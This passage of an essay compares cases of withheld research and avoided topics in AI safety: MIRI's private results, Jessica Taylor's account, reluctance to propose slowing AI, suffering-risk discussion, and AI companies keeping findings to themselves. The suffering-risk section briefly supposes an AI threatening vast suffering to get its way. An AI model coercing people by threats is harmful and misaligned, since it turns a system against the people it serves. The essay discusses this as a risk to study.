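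Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get criticism from outsiders and show donors that its work was worth funding. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the decision was useful if only because it would show others the consequences of such a step (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

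Two years later, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had been looking for new foundations for AI that people could keep safe, without relying on standard machine learning methods. He couldn't tell whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's other research was still private, and its published work was not representative of the rest.

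MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure, which the man at the imaginary institute would not do. But other researchers would have learned most from knowing why the work failed, and they could not help figure that out without seeing it. Someone outside MIRI with the same idea could not know whether to abandon it or try a better version.

MIRI kept its results secret mainly to prevent harm, and partly for convenience. Soares described how the results could cause harm, but only in general terms, and admitted he was not trying to persuade a sceptic. His reason for secrecy has also weakened by his own account. In 2018 he wrote that MIRI's results were less likely to speed up AI if existing methods were already close to producing human-level systems. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when such systems would arrive, and the median was nine years. Some of the results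 may still be dangerous, since an idea that fails to make AI safe could still make it more capable. But MIRI has good reason to review the old results and decide which still need protection.

### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described the early period of this secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on reasoning and shared many of MIRI's social connections.) She wrote that many colleagues had secret projects and that managers told researchers not to ask each other about their work, since an answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to tell an executive about their work instead, and the executive could introduce people with similar projects.

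She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive. They said that a real conversation about the question in her community would make AI come sooner. Executives also discouraged her from revealing things that might damage the "brand" of the two organisations. If her account is right, the same people warned her about both danger and reputation, and she could not easily question either warning in public.

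The replies focused on another part of the post, where Taylor linked this atmosphere to her own mental health crisis. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger well known in the community, answered that she had left out a more important influence, a social circle outside MIRI. He later added that the man at the centre of that circle disagreed with him, and that they were still trying to work out what had happened. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor noted that her first post had fallen from a score of more than 200 before Alexander's comment to 61 afterwards, while his comment had 382.

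Those votes are weak evidence about the secrecy. Alexander disputed the cause of the crisis, and he could be right about that even if managers did tell researchers not to ask about each other's work. Soares disputed some of Taylor's recollections and thought that many of her claims had some truth in them but were distorted. He and Taylor were both recalling conversations from about four years earlier, so the exact wording of the rules remains uncertain.

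As Taylor describes it, the rule against asking was stricter than its purpose required. Telling a colleague "I'm on a secret project" reveals almost nothing about how to build AI, and Conjecture's written policy lets employees say that. Soares's argument for closed retreats also works against secrecy between colleagues, because researchers may think better when outsiders can't hear them but still need somebody who can point out their mistakes.

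The advice against estimating when AI would arrive looks even weaker. Other people had already published such estimates, so Taylor could at most have drawn attention to the subject, and nobody seems to have explained to her who would build AI faster because of her post. MIRI has since published its own researchers' estimates, perhaps because it decided that by 2024 the subject was getting so much attention that one more would make no difference. On the available evidence, this refusal was closer to taboo avoidance than the decision to keep technical results private was, but that judgement depends heavily on one person's memory.

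### The reluctance to propose slowing AI

In December 2022 Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She wrote that people around her had believed for years that AI might kill everyone, yet had hardly considered trying to slow it down. Instead, they planned to work out how to make AI safe before somebody built a dangerous version.

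People had reasons to avoid discussing whether to slow AI, though no forum had banned the subject. Many thought a slowdown was impossible, or that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. Grace replied that people often imagined only extreme measures, but that a researcher who chose different work would also slow AI a little. She pointed out that societies have held back from other tempting technologies, such as human cloning.

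Scott Alexander had described a social reason that August. He asked readers to imagine that environmental campaigners and oil company employees belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. AI safety researchers were in a similar position because many of their friends and employers were building AI. A campaign against AI companies might end the cooperation that safety research needed. It would also make the researchers' social lives less pleasant, so a person could sincerely believe the strategic argument against campaigning and still find it convenient.

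Both obstacles shrank within months. ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter, signed by thousands of people, asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in an article for *TIME*. In January 2024 MIRI reported that his article had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected. One of MIRI's main goals was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed in a note to the same announcement. She thought technical arguments addressed to officials and AI companies would achieve more in the next few years than appeals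 to the public.

The feared harm depended on how people would react to a proposal, which can be observed, and MIRI found that it had been too pessimistic about their reactions. This fits the experiments in which people overestimated how badly others would respond to controversial research. But ChatGPT had changed the audience, so the same article might have met only ridicule in 2016, and some early silence may have been sensible. A warm public reception also doesn't show that campaigning left relations with AI companies unharmed.

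A reasonable doubt about strategy seems to have become a habit. People could describe the harm they feared, but most of it was political failure or lost goodwill, and few had tested how likely it was. Their silence also left less time to prepare a workable agreement to slow AI, which takes years. The methods for checking compliance that Scher collected in 2026 would have been just as useful earlier. This judgment rests mainly on Grace's impression of the people around her, and other parts of the field may have talked about slowing AI more freely.

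### Risks of extreme suffering

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible futures with far more suffering than all of history so far. An AI might cause suffering on this scale by accident, or threaten to cause it in order to get its way. Some people who work on these risks won't describe the scenarios in detail, and others in AI safety avoid the subject altogether. They disagree about how much anyone should discuss openly.

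The strongest reason for caution is that a detailed study of which threats would work, and against whom, could help someone who wanted to make them. An agent can pressure another by threatening to bring about whatever the other most wants to prevent. Vivid descriptions can also cause readers lasting distress, and a reader who concludes that the future will be terrible might decide that human extinction would be better. Very few would act on that thought, but the harm could be enormous if one did. Some also fear that the subject hurts AI safety's reputation by making it look strange.

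People who favour openness answer that nobody can prevent a danger that researchers are afraid to discuss. Few people work on suffering risks, and newcomers can't join them if they never hear about the subject. Researchers can also study most of the useful questions without describing any torture, such as how AI systems might make credible promises without also making credible threats. If serious people say nothing, the public will learn about the subject from lurid accounts such as those of Roko's basilisk.

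The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London-based organisation with the equivalent of about ten full-time staff in 2020, has shown that much of this work can be public. It had published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems and planned to make that its main priority for 2021, according to its account on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Does the Center on Long-Term Risk get funding*.

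Its parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, had tried a compromise in 2019. With Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, it developed guidelines that asked people with pessimistic views of the future to acknowledge moral uncertainty and anticipate misunderstandings. Companion guidelines asked others who work on the long-term future to mention the concerns of people focused on suffering. The philosopher Simon Knutsson objected that such guidelines would discourage people from expressing pessimistic views, especially since Open Philanthropy was also an important funder. His concern is fair, because a request to write carefully may feel like an order when it comes from somebody who decides on grants.

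People also disagree about how to argue for more openness. A cautious person may ask critics to raise their doubts in private first, since nobody can undo a publication. That is sensible for a detailed scenario, but critics who have already done this and heard no convincing answer need some way to appeal. Otherwise the people who favour secrecy also decide whether anyone may question it.

The tests support different answers for different parts of the subject. Withholding a detailed account of effective threats is hazard restraint, because the likely misuser can be identified and everyone else loses little. Fear of distressing readers justifies plain language and a warning, so that they can choose whether to read on. Neither reason justifies avoiding the whole subject, nor does fear of looking strange, which is a matter of embarrassment. These judgements are less certain than those in the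 other cases, because much of the dispute is private and little evidence exists about how readers react. The experiments on AI training data suggest that one more essay is unlikely to teach a model to make threats, though they did not test this directly.

### Findings that companies keep to themselves

AI companies have a stronger motive than forums or charities to hide bad news, because the news is about a product they sell. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025) sorts the ways a company can obscure a risk into four types, drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. The examples in the table are invented.

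| Type of practice | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Influences which research takes place, and how | It never tests whether its chatbot makes lonely users lonelier |
| Visibility | Controls who sees the results, inside and outside | It runs the test and shows the result only to its lawyers |
| Credibility | Shapes how people interpret the evidence and how far they trust it | It pays for a harsh review of an outside study |
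| Acknowledgment | Avoids or limits recognition of the risk | It knows about the problem but describes each complaint as an isolated case |

The first type is a form of not inquiring, so only the second is a refusal to disclose in the ordinary sense. If a company never ran a test, a regulator who demanded every document would find no results from it. Not inquiring can also look innocent from outside, because every company has to leave most questions unstudied.

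In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Staff also described a reluctance to publish results that would help competitors or make the company's Gemini models look worse than rivals. In December *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. OpenAI disputed this account. One of its executives told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them.

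The reports rely largely on anonymous sources, who may have been disappointed about their own papers. Companies may also keep real trade secrets, and a commercial delay can have a useful side effect. If DeepMind holds back a better way to train AI for six months, rivals get it later, which is what MIRI wanted when it kept its own results private. So a selfish motive doesn't show that a refusal does harm. But this doesn't justify withholding a finding that one company's model is less safe than another's, or that AI is likely to put people out of work. If the reports are accurate, those refusals protect reputations, and they withhold information that customers and governments need and that nobody could use as a weapon.

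Outsiders can seldom check AI companies' safety claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the companies, or evaluators they hire, are largely responsible for verifying safety, and that the companies' secrecy makes it difficult or impossible for others to test their claims. The problem is worse for models that a company uses only internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that companies increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight and little guidance on what to disclose.

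Some companies have promised to tell governments about serious dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records two of these promises. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the second level of its own safety scale. Google DeepMind said that it "aims to share information" with the authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a material risk that the company had not reduced. These promises could expose a dangerous model to review, but they would not cover an embarrassing paper about jobs, and each company decides whether its own model meets the conditions for notification.

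Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of remedy, including outside risk assessments, limits on confidentiality agreements, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory experiments. Whistleblowers can reveal a result that a company has hidden, but only compulsory experiments would produce one that it has avoided finding. Heavier liability for dangers a company knew about would give it a reason not to look for them, so Ezell and Bucknall also consider wider legal privileges, which could let companies investigate a risk without having to hand their notes to people who sue them.

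### How the cases compare

| Refusal | Did anyone name a path to harm? | Could outsiders review it? | Did it outlive its reason? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's basilisk | Yes, in public and in alarming terms | Not on LessWrong, where the subject was banned | Yes, once other sites had described it | Probably hazard restraint, on weak grounds |
| MIRI's technical results | Yes, in general terms | No | Probably in part | Mainly hazard restraint, with convenience |
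| Taylor's estimate of when AI would arrive | Only vaguely, by her account | No | Probably | Closer to taboo avoidance |
| Slowing AI | Yes, mostly political harm | Yes, since anyone could argue the point | Largely, by 2023 | A strategic doubt that became a habit |
| Suffering risks | Yes for detailed threats, less clearly for the whole subject | Partly | Not for detailed threats | Restraint for the details, often discomfort for the rest |
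| Company findings | Mostly harm to the company | Rarely, without a leak | Unclear, since a commercial reason can last for years | Often self-protection, if the reports are right |

Yudkowsky and Soares both explained how they feared harm could come about, but their refusals were still hard to correct. Few outsiders could examine the evidence, and MIRI took two years to announce that its secret project had failed. The reluctance to discuss slowing AI rested on equally uncertain predictions, but nobody had forbidden the subject, so Grace could challenge those predictions in a single essay.

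Most of these refusals also had no agreed end. LessWrong's ban lasted about five years, and Soares allowed for very long delays without naming a date for review. The only fixed period in the five cases is the six-month delay that DeepMind reportedly set for its strategic papers to keep ahead of competitors.
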